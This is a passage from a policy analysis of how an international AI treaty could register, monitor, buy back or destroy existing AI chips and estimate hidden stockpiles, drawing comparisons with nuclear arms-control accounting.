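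Each state would have 120 days to find every such group on its territory, register it and move it to a declared facility. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors would compare inventories with documents, accompany the national authorities and watch transfers. States could also carry out challenge inspections of sites they suspected.

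Most chips would stay where they are. A large data center could remain in place and privately owned once it had monitoring equipment. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would go to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This rule would let states deal with chips that are too old or too distrusted to monitor in use.

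Holdings below the limit could stay unmonitored if their owners did not combine them, network them or rotate them between sites. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals.

An appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest groups:

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time the group needs for 10^24 operations |
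|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. For all but the largest group size, the deadlines roughly match the time a group would need to break the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations. The deadlines work only if each group acts alone. Ten hidden groups of 100 that cooperated efficiently could reach the cap in about 12 days, long before day 100.

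The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text. The text gives states 120 days for every covered group, but the appendix's estimate for the smallest groups is two years. Two years seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues think groups below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### What an exchange would cost

Resale prices for H100s are hard to establish, so the 2025 purchase price is a better starting point. Sixteen chips cost $500,000, or $31,250 each, so replacing 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If used H100s sold for half as much, governments could buy 100,000 for about $1.6 billion. Owners might refuse that price because it is only about a year's revenue. An H100 rented out 60 percent of the time at nearly $3 an hour brings in about $15,000 a year before costs.

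An exchange makes more sense for A100s, which are harder to verify and worth less. The million or so Ampere chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Matching that with new chips would cost about $9.4 billion at the same price per H100-equivalent. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, so some owners might pay part of the cost. But the exchange could not start until chips that both sides accept as verifiable are on sale.

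Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities and offer benefits such as subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them in secret. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate owners whose chips it seized. A poorer state might struggle to pay, but richer states would have a reason to help because chips hidden there would put them at risk too.

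Buying back smuggled chips without asking how the owners got them would reward people who broke export laws, but confiscating the chips would give owners a reason to keep hiding them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Buying them all at half the 2025 price would cost about $10 billion. That may be a reasonable price for chips that inspectors would otherwise have to search for one warehouse at a time. Governments should exclude chips bought after they announce the program, or people will buy more chips to sell to them.

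### Destroying chips

Once inspectors have physical access to chips, they can verify destruction more easily than any restriction on use. Scher and colleagues still prefer monitoring for most chips because it lets people keep using existing AI services. They acknowledge that if states destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a government that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to respond.

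The draft requires supervised destruction of chips that leave service. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that they no longer exist, and owners may not salvage or resell parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as scrap.

States could also agree to destroy a fixed share of their chips. The larger the share, the more an undeclared reserve matters. Suppose a state declares a million chips and hides another 30,000. If it destroys half of the declared chips, it keeps 530,000 instead of 500,000, or 6 percent more than agreed. If it destroys 95 percent, it keeps 80,000 instead of 50,000, or 60 percent more.

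### Estimating the hidden remainder

A verifier can estimate how many chips are hidden by subtraction:

hidden chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips declared

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest comparing a country's chip imports with what its declared facilities need, since imports far above that amount would be a sign of hidden facilities. They note that a state could evade this check by making its own chips or using older ones.

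Even a small percentage error in an estimate of total production can amount to a large number of chips. Suppose sales records show that chipmakers have produced 50 million H100-equivalents, give or take 3 percent, and owners declare 49 million. The gap is one million, but the production figure could be off by 1.5 million in either direction, so the undeclared stock could be anywhere from zero to 2.5 million.

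A run of 10^27 operations takes 79,000 H100s for a year. To rule out a hidden stock of that size by subtraction, the verifier would need totals accurate to about one part in 630. For a run of 10^24 operations, the totals would have to be accurate to one part in 630,000.

Chips that failed before the agreement make this harder, because nobody certified their destruction. If owners said they had already scrapped 2 percent of the 50 million, and a tenth of those claims were false, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the accounts.

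Serial numbers would help more than better totals, because each number that inspectors could not match would identify a particular chip, whose first buyer they could question. But this depends on chipmakers providing honest lists, and Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them (the figures appear to be H100-equivalents). In a rough count based on this data, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

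The figure is useful as an order of magnitude, but it isn't a firm limit. Tracing a chip to a company does not show which building it is in, and a state could secretly take over chips from a company whose purchases are all on record.

Searching for data center buildings can narrow the gap, but mostly for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think verifiers can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

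Because small sites can share one training run, Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

### Nuclear accounting and its limits

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states that have renounced nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. The early system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites, often with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version, although there have been few known attempts to cheat it.

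For chips, this suggests that a register needs a separate effort to find what is missing from it. The comparison is weaker for detection. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers similar accounting for chips, from the factory to the data center, but points out that chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at borders. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. That seems too strong as long as leading training runs need many thousands of specialized chips, but it will become more accurate if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed.

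An article in War on the Rocks calls the arms control analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors need to see and what secrets they might learn, but verification cannot give rivals a shared interest in restraint.

AI researchers have made less use of the closest nuclear parallel to old chips, the long-running effort to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons). UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024) explains that a 1995 report on the talks explicitly covered future production but left states free to raise past production, and that it is still disputed whether a treaty should include existing stocks. An AI agreement that covered only new chips would invite the same argument about existing ones. But plutonium lasts for thousands of years, whereas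 most chips will wear out within a decade or two. Until then, better software makes old chips more useful.

### Objections to concentrating chips

Concentrating these chips requires coercion. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse. They would add mandatory reporting, searches and sting operations against smugglers. States outside the agreement would lose access to new chips and could face sanctions, or more forceful action if they worked toward superintelligence. Putting this much pressure on someone who owns 24 GPUs is hard to justify unless even a small hidden cluster could be catastrophic. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that takes thousands of chips for months, which would exempt almost every university and small firm.

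Under the stricter limit, a university with three GPU servers would have to move them to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since many people already use remote computers through the cloud. That seems right for most research, but a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises would lose more. Chips could also sit idle until monitored facilities had room for them. The draft's training rules might be a bigger burden than the move. Any training run above 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need advance approval and could use only techniques on an approved list.

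Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power. The draft treaty would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body. Gathering chips in fewer places also makes them easier to disable. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as an advantage because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point, but a government that fears sabotage may see it as a reason to refuse to concentrate its chips.

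Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence, but it does little to justify the same controls in an agreement with a more modest aim.

States would lose little useful computing if they retired only the chips that are hardest to verify. Ampere chips probably provide about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power today. Retiring every Hopper chip as well would remove roughly another 9 percent. The losses would be uneven, because a state that cannot buy new chips may depend on its old ones for most of its computing. Such a state would have more reason than others to reject the agreement, or to sign it and hide some of its chips.
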